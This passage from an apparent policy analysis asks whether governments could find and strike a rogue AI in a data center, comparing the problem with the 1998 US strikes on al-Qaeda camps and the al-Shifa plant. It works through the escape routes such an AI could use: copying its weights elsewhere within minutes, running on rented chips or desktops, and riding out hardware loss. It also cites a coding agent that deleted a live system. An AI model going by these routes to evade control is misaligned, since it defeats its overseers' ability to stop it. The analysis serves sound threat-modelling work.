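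| Tests passed | Chance that the real site is still on the list | Other buildings left, from 1,000 | Other buildings left, from 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.1 | 500 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.001 | 5 |

If the candidates are the roughly one thousand data centers above 10 megawatts, one test narrows them to about 11, each with about a 1 in 12 chance of being the target. Inspectors could visit all of them, but bombing them would be irresponsible.

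A 100-kilowatt site could hide among closer to five million ordinary buildings. A building flagged by one test has about a 1 in 56,000 chance of being the target. If three tests flag it, the chance rises to about 1 in 8, but three tests also have a 27 per cent chance of discarding the real site. These figures are optimistic, because no known detector comes near a 90 per cent detection rate for sites this small.

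A reliable tip can help more than another test. If an informant narrows the search from five million buildings to a thousand, false alarms fall 5,000-fold, whereas another test reduces them only 100-fold. Epoch's search in Mississippi worked much the same way.

### Would governments see more?

Governments would almost certainly see more than open researchers do, but nobody outside government can say how much more. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. Better sensors would probably help most between 1 and 10 megawatts, where a site still has some unusual equipment. They would help much less at 100 kilowatts, where almost nothing on the outside of the building indicates what is inside.

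Governments may learn more about small sites from people and purchases than from images. They can recruit spies, protect whistleblowers and trace payments. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) suggests auditing organisations that seem to be buying computing equipment without disclosing it, much as banking authorities look for people who split large sums into small payments to avoid reporting rules. It estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would cost roughly $441 million, which would be hard to spend unnoticed. Running a trained model costs far less, so a rogue AI that had already been trained might leave a much smaller trail.

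The same paper recommends short-notice inspections, like the 18 a year that the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. The paper concludes that no single method would defeat a determined state, but several together could expose a secret project.

Many of these methods depend on the host government. Inspectors need its permission to enter, as do aircraft to fly over, and electricity companies are unlikely to hand over their records against its wishes. Seismic and acoustic sensors can help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Without the host's help, an attacker would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies, intercepted communications and trade records from other countries. Intercepts may reveal little about a training cluster because most of its traffic never leaves the building.

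A government that did not know about the hardware might well open its records and let inspectors in, and a search could then find much smaller sites. If the government was protecting the AI, it would refuse, and an attacker considering force would have to rely on what it could learn without that access.

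## How sure can an attacker be of what is inside?

An attacker can find a building without knowing what goes on inside it. American officials had little doubt about what the Khost camps were for. But on the day the United States struck the camps, it also destroyed a factory in Khartoum, Sudan, and nobody has settled whether that factory ever made anything except medicines.

### The al-Shifa plant

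After the embassy bombings, Clinton's advisers considered two targets in Sudan, where bin Laden had lived until 1996. One was a tannery they believed he owned. Clinton took it off the list because he saw little point in killing uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. The other was al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant. The 9/11 Commission records that intelligence reports linked the plant to bin Laden's money and to an ingredient of nerve gas.

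The main evidence was a soil sample that a CIA operative had collected near the plant. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the operative had supposedly taken it two months before the attack. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The CIA concluded that EMPTA had no commercial use, so its presence pointed to weapons.

The link to bin Laden was weaker. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) later set it out in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, a memo for Berger to send to Clinton. Mary McCarthy was the senior intelligence official on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president. According to the memo, a former money manager for bin Laden said bin Laden had invested in the plant, and another source said bin Laden owned it. The plant's general manager lived in a house where bin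 Laden had once lived.

American intelligence agencies also believed, partly because of the soil sample, that the plant was part of a state arms corporation that bin Laden had helped to fund. An error in the sample would therefore have weakened both the claim that the plant handled EMPTA and the claim that it belonged to the corporation.

Some of the agreement among officials was misleading too. Two days before the embassy bombings, Clarke's staff wrote that bin Laden almost certainly had access to VX from a plant in Sudan. Senior State Department officials thought they had independently received a similar assessment, but the Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

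McCarthy was not convinced at the time. According to the 9/11 Commission, she told Berger on 11 August, nine days before the strike, that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options. She called the link to bin Laden rather uncertain. Attorney General Janet Reno also had qualms, and later said that the "premise kept shifting".

Berger wondered what would happen if the United States spared the plant and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later, as a Japanese cult had done in Tokyo in 1995. By the early hours of 20 August, the president's advisers thought they had enough evidence, though the Commission describes no new evidence about the plant reaching them after McCarthy's warning.

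### The dispute afterwards

Sudan let journalists visit the ruins, which looked like those of a harmless medicine factory. Two former members of the NSC staff, writing in The New York Review of Books, defended the strike but admitted that officials had made damaging errors. The CIA knew that the plant made medicines, but this information never reached Berger or the cabinet. Officials also said at first that the plant was producing chemical weapons, when the evidence showed only that EMPTA was present. They also did not know that the plant had recently acquired a new owner, a businessman named Salah Idris. Intelligence sources later disagreed about whether he had any connection with bin Laden.

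Idris challenged the soil evidence. A chemist, Thomas Tullius, reported on samples from 13 places at the plant, including a septic tank that collected chemicals from the whole site. None contained EMPTA or the substance it breaks down into. The World Socialist Web Site (1999), a strongly partisan source, reports these results and says that NSC officials refused to let independent analysts check the government's own evidence. Tests after the attack cannot prove that EMPTA was never there, but the tank had survived intact and was a good place to look, so the result counts against the CIA's account.

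The United States may also have hit the wrong building. Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, testified at the 2001 trial of the embassy bombers that he had visited Hilat Koko, another district of Khartoum, in 1993 or early 1994. He said people there had told him al-Qaeda was helping the Sudanese government make chemical weapons. The two former NSC officials thought both sites were probably involved. That is possible, but their view depends on the soil sample being reliable.

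Clinton himself asked in April 2000 whether the CIA had picked the wrong target. He had been reading about CIA officers who were punished after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Clarke and McCarthy prepared a reply that defended the strike but conceded that the case for it rested on "incomplete, but persuasive" information. The reply went out under Berger's name, so it is weak evidence that McCarthy had changed her mind.

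Clinton, Vice President Al Gore, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all told the 9/11 Commission that the decision was right, citing the soil sample. The Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. On the published record, officials had good reason to suspect the plant and investigate it further, but McCarthy's advice to wait looks sound.

The Commission's staff found that the dispute "shadowed" later discussions about how good the intelligence on other targets had to be, although Berger said he had felt no constraint.

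### Is a data center more like al-Shifa than like a camp?

As a building, a data center is more like a medicine factory than a terrorist camp. An attacker looking from above can tell what a camp is for by its firing ranges and obstacle courses. A medicine factory and a data center both have lawful everyday uses, and someone could put either to a harmful use without changing the outside. Either may be in a city and may change owners without a foreign government noticing.

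The attacker also has to be right about several things at once, so it can be fairly sure of each and still have little better than an even chance of being right about all of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that it is 80 per cent sure that it has the right building, 80 per cent sure that a rogue AI has been running there, and 80 per cent sure that the AI is still there. If each figure assumes that the earlier judgements are correct, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent.

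The comparison is weaker on evidence. EMPTA can leak into the ground, whereas a computation leaves no residue for an operative to collect. A chemical plant also needs particular ingredients to make VX, but the same AI chips can serve a company's customers in the morning and a rogue AI in the afternoon. A two-month-old soil sample was poor evidence about al-Shifa, and two-month-old information about what a chip was running would be almost worthless.

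In one respect, a data center might be easier to identify. An AI that acts on the outside world has to communicate, and its messages pass through networks and leave records on other people's computers. Investigators could try to trace those records back to the machines, whereas they had no such trail from a nerve agent that nobody had used.

### Two strikes that officials called off

Four months after their doubts about the building at al-Shifa, officials were also unsure of bin Laden's whereabouts. On 20 December 1998, the CIA received a report that he would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. Gary Schroen, the CIA's lead officer in the field, urged an attack that night because there might not be another chance.

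Clinton's advisers held an urgent teleconference and decided against the strike. Zinni expected well over 200 bystanders to be killed or hurt and feared damage to a nearby mosque. An intelligence officer on the military's Joint Staff put the number at about half that and did not expect the mosque to be damaged. Tenet remembered doubts about the source, and no one had seen bin Laden for a few hours.

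Clarke wrote a few weeks later that the advisers had weighed 50 per cent confidence in the intelligence against perhaps 300 casualties. If the United States had launched many strikes on those terms, it would have caused about 600 casualties for each time bin Laden was in the house at launch. The figure would be higher for each time he was still there when the missiles landed, because he could have left while they were in flight. Later intelligence suggested that he had left before missiles would have landed. The Joint Staff's deputy director for operations accepted this but still thought the United States should have fired.

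In February 1999 the problem was that visitors from the United Arab Emirates might be with bin Laden. Reports placed him at a small desert camp south of Kandahar, beside a larger hunting camp that the visitors were reportedly using. The site was far from any town, so a strike would have endangered few Afghan civilians. By 9 February the United States had confirmed the hunting camp's position and spotted an official Emirati aircraft nearby. It could not locate bin Laden's quarters as precisely, but Afghan informants said he regularly visited the Emiratis and expected him to be at their camp until at least midmorning on 11 February.

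The military was preparing to hit the hunting camp that morning, but no order came, and by the next day bin Laden had apparently moved on. CIA and Pentagon officials said that policymakers had feared killing an Emirati prince. Clarke said the intelligence was dubious and the CIA seemed to him to be proposing to attack America's best counterterrorism ally in the Gulf. Schroen thought the reports were very reliable and regarded the decision not to strike as a lost chance to kill bin Laden.

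On 7 March Clarke telephoned an Emirati official to raise concerns about contacts with bin Laden. Less than a week later, satellite images showed that someone had hurriedly taken down the camp. CIA officers were furious, because they had hoped bin Laden would return. Asking the people at a target for information can warn them that someone is watching. An attacker who asked a data center's owner about a suspicious customer would run the same risk, especially if the AI could read the owner's email.

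### What could identify an AI at work?

Satellite photographs can reveal a large data center but little about what it is running. Once a site is operating, they may show little activity except parked cars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Photographs taken during construction sometimes reveal how many rows of equipment a hall will hold, but not which programs the equipment will run. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* lists the power, estimated compute and operator of 75 sites, and none of those facts would show whether a site was running a rogue AI.

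Network traffic is more promising. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control. They think the most reliable place to look is the traffic between AI agents and the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on such a company has to contact it each time it needs the model. But a rogue AI with its own copy of the weights would not have to, and the paper finds that outsiders can see less as agents move onto local machines. Bollinger and colleagues stress that nobody has tested their methods on a confirmed case.

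The most revealing evidence is usually held privately. Bollinger and colleagues cite a model's internal activity data and a company's logs of requests to the model as examples. They rate the chance of spotting an AI copying itself across cloud machines as low using public sources, but high if a regulator can demand the records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers stronger methods, mostly for checking that a data center is not secretly training a large model. Inspectors could rerun part of a declared job and check whether the results match, but they would need the owner's code and a computer that both sides trusted. They could also try to tell jobs apart by how much power the chips draw. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a state trying to cheat, though easier if the inspectors can see the code for a while.

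A secure processor beside each chip could compare what is in the chip's memory with what the owner says the chip is running. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips. Most of the methods they discuss still need years of development. Whistleblowers are an exception, since governments have long experience with them. Whistleblowers also don't need the owner's permission.

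The table sorts the evidence by whose help an attacker would need. The entries are partly inferences from these sources.

| Evidence | What it might show | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A working data center of roughly a certain size | Nobody's |
| Intercepted traffic | Which outside computers the site contacts | A network company's, unless spies can tap the line |
| An informant | Whatever the staff know | One employee's |
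| Customer and billing records | Who rents which machines | The operator's |
| Power readings from the chips | Perhaps whether they are training a model or running one | The owner's |
| Inspection of the machines | Which weights are loaded and what instructions the AI has received | The owner's, unless troops or police seize the building |

Even inspectors with full access might not be sure what is inside. If a rogue AI is an escaped copy of a popular model, its weights may be identical to those that thousands of customers use legitimately. Inspectors would then have to work out who was giving the model instructions and what it was doing. The owner may not know either, just as OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing in 2026.

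### Sharing a building with hospitals and banks

A camp usually belonged to one group or a few allied ones, while many data centers rent space or computing time to hundreds of unrelated customers. A rogue AI, or a person helping it, could rent capacity through a shell company, and the AI could then run in the same building as a hospital's patient records and a bank's payment system. An attacker might be certain that the AI was there and still have no acceptable way to bomb the building, even before considering the law on civilian buildings.

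This makes shared tenancy a different problem from al-Shifa, where better intelligence could have settled whether the plant was a proper target. Better intelligence about a shared data center might show that it was both a rogue AI's base and an essential civilian service. The attacker would need to know which machines the AI was using, and probably only the operator knows that. The operator could also suspend a single account, which would harm far fewer people than a missile would.

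A foreign company may run the site, which could help an attacker. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centers outside the United States and warn that a country may lack control over a site on its own soil if a foreign entity runs it. If an American company ran the site, for instance, the US government might be able to get the customer records or have the account closed without asking the host government.

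### When officials do not know who attacked

Identifying a building's contents is harder still if nobody knows what kind of adversary to look for. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises didn't know this at the start, and Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs the players debated who was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to move forces to deter it around Taiwan, but they could hardly do that while also asking for China's help against a rogue AI.

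Besides isolating suspect data centers, they found other steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which can be hard from outside. Bollinger and colleagues describe an incident in December 2025 in which an Amazon coding agent, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. The outage might have looked much like sabotage to a customer.

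Players also said that the US government would have limited ability to monitor the AI and would depend on information from the owners of the affected networks. That was a problem even for machines in the United States, where the government can go to court.

Smith and colleagues found that the players would act more aggressively if they did not know whether more attacks were coming. The thought of nerve gas in the subway had a similar effect on Berger, but in Kandahar officials held back out of concern for bystanders. A government facing a rogue AI would probably feel both pressures, and it might strike on evidence as weak as the soil from al-Shifa if it thought the danger was great enough.

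Isolating a suspect data center is a safer response to that pressure than bombing it, because a government that turns out to be wrong can reconnect the site. The hospital and the bank still lose service in the meantime. Isolation is also much easier at home than abroad, where cutting off one building usually requires help from the host government or the companies that connect it.

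## Can the target leave before the strike arrives?

Even an attacker who has found the right building and knows what is inside may hit it too late. In Afghanistan, the United States needed hours to act on a report of bin Laden's whereabouts, and by then he had often moved. A rogue AI could leave while its chips stayed where they were, if someone, or the AI itself, copied its weights to another building.

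### The race in Afghanistan

According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, before a Tomahawk missile could hit its target, the ships carrying the missiles had to move into position, then officials had to authorise the strike, crews had to prepare the missiles, and the missiles had to fly there. The last report of Bin Laden's location was usually not recent, and even when it was, he might move at any point in the hours these steps took.

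Officials therefore asked for "actionable intelligence", meaning precise information on where bin Laden would be and how long he would stay there. This required a forecast, which is much harder to get than a sighting.

Firing at more places could make up for some of the uncertainty. When a source reported in December 1998 that bin Laden was in a building in Kandahar, the military prepared to strike that building and other places where he might be. But each extra target put more bystanders at risk. Zinni pointed out that bin Laden was mostly in populated areas and that some missiles would go astray. He thought a strike might kill up to 2,000 civilians.

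Bin Laden may also have had help. The American government had information that Hamid Gul, a former head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, contacted Taliban leaders in July 1999. Gul, by then a private citizen, told them that the United States was not planning to attack. He promised them three or four hours' warning of any new missile launch, as he said he had given them "last time".

Gul's claim is hard to assess, and he may have exaggerated what he knew. "Last time" was presumably August 1998, and bin Laden does seem to have left a few hours before those missiles landed. But the missiles still killed people in the camps, so any warning either reached only a few or came too late for the rest. Gul's assurance to the Taliban was also shaky because American officials were considering a strike in Ghazni the same month he gave it.

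The fear of leaks still affected planning. American officers worried that if commandos used a base in the region, pro-Taliban members of Pakistan's military would warn bin Laden.

Officials sometimes passed up a strike for reasons other than speed. In May 1999, sources reported bin Laden's whereabouts in Kandahar in great detail over five nights. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit complained that officials had passed up three chances in 36 hours. Tenet later said that the reports came from a single, uncorroborated source and that a strike might have killed bystanders. Bin Laden could have left while officials looked for a second source. After July 1999, the military never again readied cruise missiles for a strike on him.

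Some officers wanted to shorten the delay by keeping forces nearby. One special operations commander argued that troops sent into the region would gather their own intelligence once there. In 2000, planners also worked on the Predator, an unmanned aircraft meant to watch bin Laden and help target him. Either approach would have reduced the time between seeing him and acting, though keeping troops in the region risked disaster if the Taliban found them.

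The targets that mattered were bin Laden and the trainees, who could leave the camps before a strike arrived. If the United States had only wanted to destroy buildings, a delay of a few days would have made little difference, because the camps could not be moved.

### Chips stay where they are, but weights can be copied

The chips in a data center are like the buildings of a camp, and the model weights are roughly like its people. But chips are scarce, so they are much harder to abandon than a mud-brick house. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and that nobody could produce frontier AI chips in a secret factory today.

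A small amount of hardware, such as a container with a hundred chips, could leave on a lorry, but it would need about 100 kilowatts of power and a network connection wherever it stopped. Nobody could empty a hall of 10,000 chips in a few hours.

Unlike a person's departure, sending an AI's weights to another site leaves the original in place. A man who drives from Khost to Kandahar is no longer in Khost, but an AI can go on running in the first building while a second copy starts elsewhere.

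An AI would also depend less on warnings. Bin Laden had to be somewhere else when the missiles landed, but a copy of the weights made weeks earlier would survive a strike as well as one made that morning.

### How long does copying take?

The time needed to send a file depends on its size and on the slowest link along the way:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

A byte contains eight bits, so one terabyte (a trillion bytes) is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, sending it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

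Today's leading models are somewhat larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion weights and builds on an earlier model, Kimi K3. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded Kimi K3, which has the same number of weights, and measured the files at 1,560.94 gigabytes. That is about four and a half bits per weight, because Moonshot published the model in a compact format. At 16 bits per weight, which many models use, the files would take up 5.6 terabytes.

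| Files | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Kimi K3 (1.56 terabytes) | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours | 35 hours |
| 2.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each (5.6 terabytes) | 75 minutes | 12 hours | 5 days |

These are minimum times, since a real connection usually carries other traffic. The best private models may also be larger than Kimi K3, but their developers generally keep the sizes secret.

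At one gigabit per second, copying Kimi K3 would take about as long as the warning that Gul promised the Taliban. On a faster connection, the copy would finish before the missiles landed. An operator can gain a lot of time by limiting how fast data can leave its building. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take two weeks. The formula does not cover whether an AI could get its weights past a company's security in the first place, which is a separate and probably harder problem.

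A transfer also has to finish, because an incomplete set of weights will not normally run. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a data center's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point, which is much quicker than sending a missile. But the operator has to notice the transfer and be willing to stop it, and a host government protecting the AI might not allow that.

### What does a copy need at the other end?

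To run a copied model, the chips at its destination need enough memory to hold all the weights, plus some for the work in progress. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of the model-running software vLLM, calls for at least eight of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, and several servers if the model will have many users.

People have also run Kimi K3 on older chips. One user reported on Moonshot AI's page for the model that they ran it on 16 H200 chips in two servers. The system took 13 minutes to start, mostly to load the weights. It then produced about 17 tokens (pieces of words) per second for a single request, or about 147 per second in total across 54 simultaneous requests. Hyperstack used 32 H100 chips, at $64 an hour. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own systems, so the chips do not have to come from Nvidia.

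If suitable machines were already prepared, a new copy of Kimi K3 could be running about 34 minutes after the transfer began, with 21 minutes for copying and 13 for starting up.

Slightly smaller models can run on desktop computers. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA on Mac Studio* (2026) describes four linked desktops running Muse Spark Open, a model with nearly a trillion weights, at over 36 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

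Compression further reduces the memory a model needs, but makes the model worse. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* offers a version of a trillion-weight model that takes up 223 gigabytes instead of 1.1 terabytes and fits on one large desktop. Unsloth reports that this version keeps 91 per cent of the original's accuracy, but the test is not neutral because Unsloth made the version itself. The loss might matter a good deal on long tasks, where errors accumulate.

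A model can run on a machine with too little memory to hold all its weights. gavamedia's *deltafin*, a hobby project, runs Kimi K3 on a single Mac by fetching parts of the weights as they are needed. But fetching weights from a disk or over a network is far slower than reading them from memory, so an AI that had to run this way would probably be too slow to do much.

A shortage of chips would therefore do little to stop one copy from surviving, but it would limit how many could run. At 32 chips per copy, an AI with 100,000 H100s in one building could run about 3,000 copies of a model like Kimi K3. If it lost that building and had only 32 rented chips elsewhere, it could run only one copy. That reduction might make the strike worth doing even though it would not have stopped the AI.

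### Training is harder to scatter

An AI that had scattered its copies could keep working, but it would find it much harder to train a new model. *Agora*, a 2026 paper on training models over the internet, explains why companies normally keep their training chips together. Companies split the work among many chips, which exchange corrections to the weights after each step. None can continue until every copy of the model matches again. Training therefore normally relies on very fast links, identical chips and a stable set of machines that rarely fail.

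The 16 chips that run one copy of Kimi K3 need a fast connection to each other, but two copies can run on different continents without exchanging data.

Researchers are getting better at training models over long distances. An earlier project, INTELLECT-1, trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines around the world, but only approved participants could take part. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no one's approval. The model did about as well on standard tests as models of similar size that companies had trained in single data centers, though the paper acknowledges that differences in training data and methods make the comparison rough.

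The Covenant model has about a fortieth as many weights as Kimi K3. The gap in computing work is smaller, because Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for each token. But *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an October survey of the field, finds that training the best models still takes powerful data centers with hundreds of high-performance chips.

A state might manage with fewer, larger sites, such as the clusters of 5,000 chips that worried Scher and Thiergart in 2025. A rogue AI on a few dozen rented chips would be in a much weaker position and would probably struggle to train a more capable successor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines large-scale use of compute as thousands of chips for several months. An AI that small would fall far short of this, and well below the scale for which the paper's inspection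 methods were designed.

### Killing a leader and deleting a copy

If a missile had killed bin Laden, his followers might have found another leader, but probably not one with the same reputation and contacts. Deleting one copy of an AI achieves much less if an identical copy exists elsewhere. The deletion might destroy information that only that copy had, such as notes on its current work or passwords it had not shared, but the other copy would have the same abilities.

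The attacker must destroy every copy of the AI, so its chance of success falls quickly as the number of copies grows. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is about 35 per cent if there are ten copies (0.9 to the tenth power), and about half of one per cent if there are fifty. The attacks would also have to come close together, because any surviving copy could be copied again.

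Success would also be harder to confirm. American officials learned that they had missed bin Laden, but the ruins of a data center would not show whether a copy of the weights had left before the strike, and a stored copy could sit unused on a drive for months.

A rogue AI would be easier to trap than bin Laden was if every copy of its weights were in one building and the operator had disconnected that building from outside networks. However much warning it got, the AI could not leave unless someone carried out a drive containing its weights, whereas bin Laden could have walked out of a camp even if it had no telephone.

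An AI's ability to move depends on its network connections and the hardware available elsewhere. With both, it could be running at a second site in about half an hour while still running at the first, which no fugitive can do. But most of its computing capacity would remain in the original building, where the chips are as easy to hit as the Afghan camps were. A faster weapon would help most before the first copy leaves that building. After that, the weapon could still destroy chips sooner, but hitting one building would no longer stop the AI.

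## How much does each target depend on people?

A copy of an AI that reaches a second building still needs people there to pay for electricity, replace broken parts and maintain network links. A government might therefore stop the AI through those people, without destroying any chips. This approach is familiar from counterterrorism, because a terrorist camp is made up almost entirely of people.

### The people in a camp

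A government can kill, arrest or follow a camp's recruits, trainers, couriers and guards, or persuade them to change sides. Al-Qaeda paid its core members salaries, and it lost at least two of them over resentment about money. According to the 9/11 Commission, Jamal al-Fadl earned $500 a month while some Egyptian members earned $1,200. After bin Laden found that al-Fadl had skimmed about $110,000 and asked for it back, al-Fadl defected. He became a valuable informant for the United States and later testified about chemical weapons work in Khartoum. Another member, L'Houssaine Kherchtou, broke with bin Laden after bin Laden said he could not pay for a caesarean section that Kherchtou's wife needed.

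Losing people hurt al-Qaeda, but it replaced them. Abu Ubaidah al-Banshiri, who headed its military committee and supervised its East African cells, drowned in a ferry accident in 1996. In August 1997, members of the Kenyan cell learned that American and Kenyan agents had searched the home of their manager, Wadi al-Hage, and were tapping his telephone. Hage returned to the United States to appear before a grand jury, and Harun Fazul took over. A year later, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassy in Nairobi, killing 213 people. The 9/11 Commission thinks these disruptions may partly explain why the attack took so long.

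Trainers at a terrorist camp can take their knowledge with them and teach somewhere else. A data center's technicians matter less as individuals, because the AI's abilities are in its weights and any competent technician can do the maintenance. A government willing to kill terrorist instructors would find it much harder to justify killing these technicians, who may not know what the chips are running.

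### How often do the machines break down?

A data center needs electricity, cooling, spare parts, network links and repairs, and someone has to pay for all of it. The amount of repair work depends on how often the hardware fails.

The best-documented older case is Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of that training, on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Meta planned 47 interruptions, mostly for maintenance. Another 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The chips and their memory caused more than half of the unexpected interruptions, network switches and cables caused 35, and power supplies caused three.

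Dividing 419 by the number of chips and the number of days gives about 0.00047 interruptions per chip per day, or 0.17 per year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have an interruption every five hours, and a site with 100 chips would have one every three weeks.

Newer records show similar rates. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight chips, that is about 0.10 interruptions per chip per year. They estimate that a job with 100,000 chips would have a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times as often as that rate implies. Failures may rise faster than the number of chips, or the two figures may measure different things.

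Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s, a newer chip. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or about 0.22 per chip per year, though 17 failures are too few to give a precise rate.

### Why an interruption is not always a repair

Many interruptions end without anyone touching a machine. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites two very different estimates. Restarting the job on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In a study of 256 chips, restarting could fix 73 per cent of failures.

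Ten of the failures in Lablup's cluster produced an error code from the chip. Nvidia advised restarting the program in two cases, resetting the chip in six and rebooting the server in two. An operator can usually do all of these remotely.

Software can also move a job from a faulty server to a spare. Meta's staff had to make only three significant interventions during the 54 days of Llama 3 training, because automation handled the other interruptions. But someone still has to repair the servers that the software sets aside. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in IBM's AI clusters, where the vendor has to repair many of the faults.

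The table compares the two rates, assuming that IBM's percentages refer to servers and that each server holds eight chips.

| Chips at the site | Time between interruptions, at the Llama 3 rate | Time between hardware failures, at IBM's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1 to 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 12 to 29 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 days | 5 to 12 days |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 7 to 17 weeks |

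A site with 100,000 chips needs repair staff on every shift, while one with 100 chips might need a visit every couple of months.

A site that lost its technicians would probably decline slowly. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers as spares, and at IBM's failure rates these would run out in one to two and a half months. If every failed server then stayed off, 54 to 78 per cent of the servers would still be working after a year. The share could be higher, because resets would bring some servers back and the faults may be concentrated in a few bad machines. In Lablup's cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was kept out of a job. But the estimate leaves out shared equipment such as pumps and network switches, whose failure could stop many servers at once.

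Some faults take skilled people to diagnose, even when the hardware seems to be working. In Meta's newer job, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors, including chips that silently produced wrong results. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days.

### Running a model is more forgiving

In ordinary training, one failed chip can stop the whole job. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a job on 100,000 chips took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that left 44 per cent of the time for training. They raised this to 80 per cent by dividing the chips into groups, so that most could keep training while one group recovered.

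Copies of a finished model do not depend on each other, so a failed chip stops only one of them. At the Llama 3 rate, a copy of Kimi K3 on 32 chips would run for about two months between failures.

Running a model may also strain the hardware less. In one cluster, *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found no recorded failures of the chips or the fast links between them during evaluation jobs, which test a model by running it. This may be because the jobs were short, and a rogue AI running day and night would benefit less from that.

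Software can even keep a model running when some of its machines disappear. *SpotServe* (2023) describes a system that runs models on rented machines that the cloud company can take back at short notice. The remaining machines pass the weights among themselves and rearrange the work. If every copy of some part of the weights is gone, the system reloads that part from a disk or cloud storage. The system is meant to cut costs, but a rogue AI could use the same method to survive losing some of its hardware.

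### Two years under water without a repair

Microsoft has shown that some servers can run for years with nobody near them. In June 2018 it sank a sealed steel pod of 864 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands, and it retrieved the pod in July 2020. Fewer than 1 per cent of the underwater servers failed, according to two differing counts. ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* reports eight failures. A reader's comment on Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* gives six failures among 855 servers, compared with eight among 135 in a parallel test on land.

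Microsoft's team reported that servers in its undersea pod failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. The team suspected this was because the pod contained nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and because nobody was there to bump into the equipment. The ratio is rough because the land test had only eight failures. A reader also objected that the two setups differed, so the sea may have had little to do with the result.

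The pod is weak evidence about AI hardware. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* notes that the pod contained none of the graphics chips used for AI. It drew only 240 kilowatts, and nobody used it to train a large model. IBM's monthly failure rate is more than fifty times the pod's, though IBM's figure probably includes faults that technicians later fixed.

The study expects repairs that are routine on land to be very difficult on the seabed. Technicians often have to clean dust from a fibre or unplug and reconnect an optical transceiver, which links a chip's server to the network. Nitrogen prevents corrosion but not these faults. A state could install extra links and spare chips instead of making repairs, but the study expects this to slow the project severely. Microsoft ended its underwater project in 2024, and many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing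 sealed equipment.

These objections apply mainly to large training clusters. A sealed pod that only ran copies of a finished model could switch off its broken servers and keep running on the rest.

### Stopping a site without explosives

A government can stop a large site in several ways by cutting off what it needs. The quickest is to cut the power. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips started or stopped work together, the site's power draw could change by tens of megawatts, enough to strain the grid. A site like that can hardly operate without the electricity company's cooperation.

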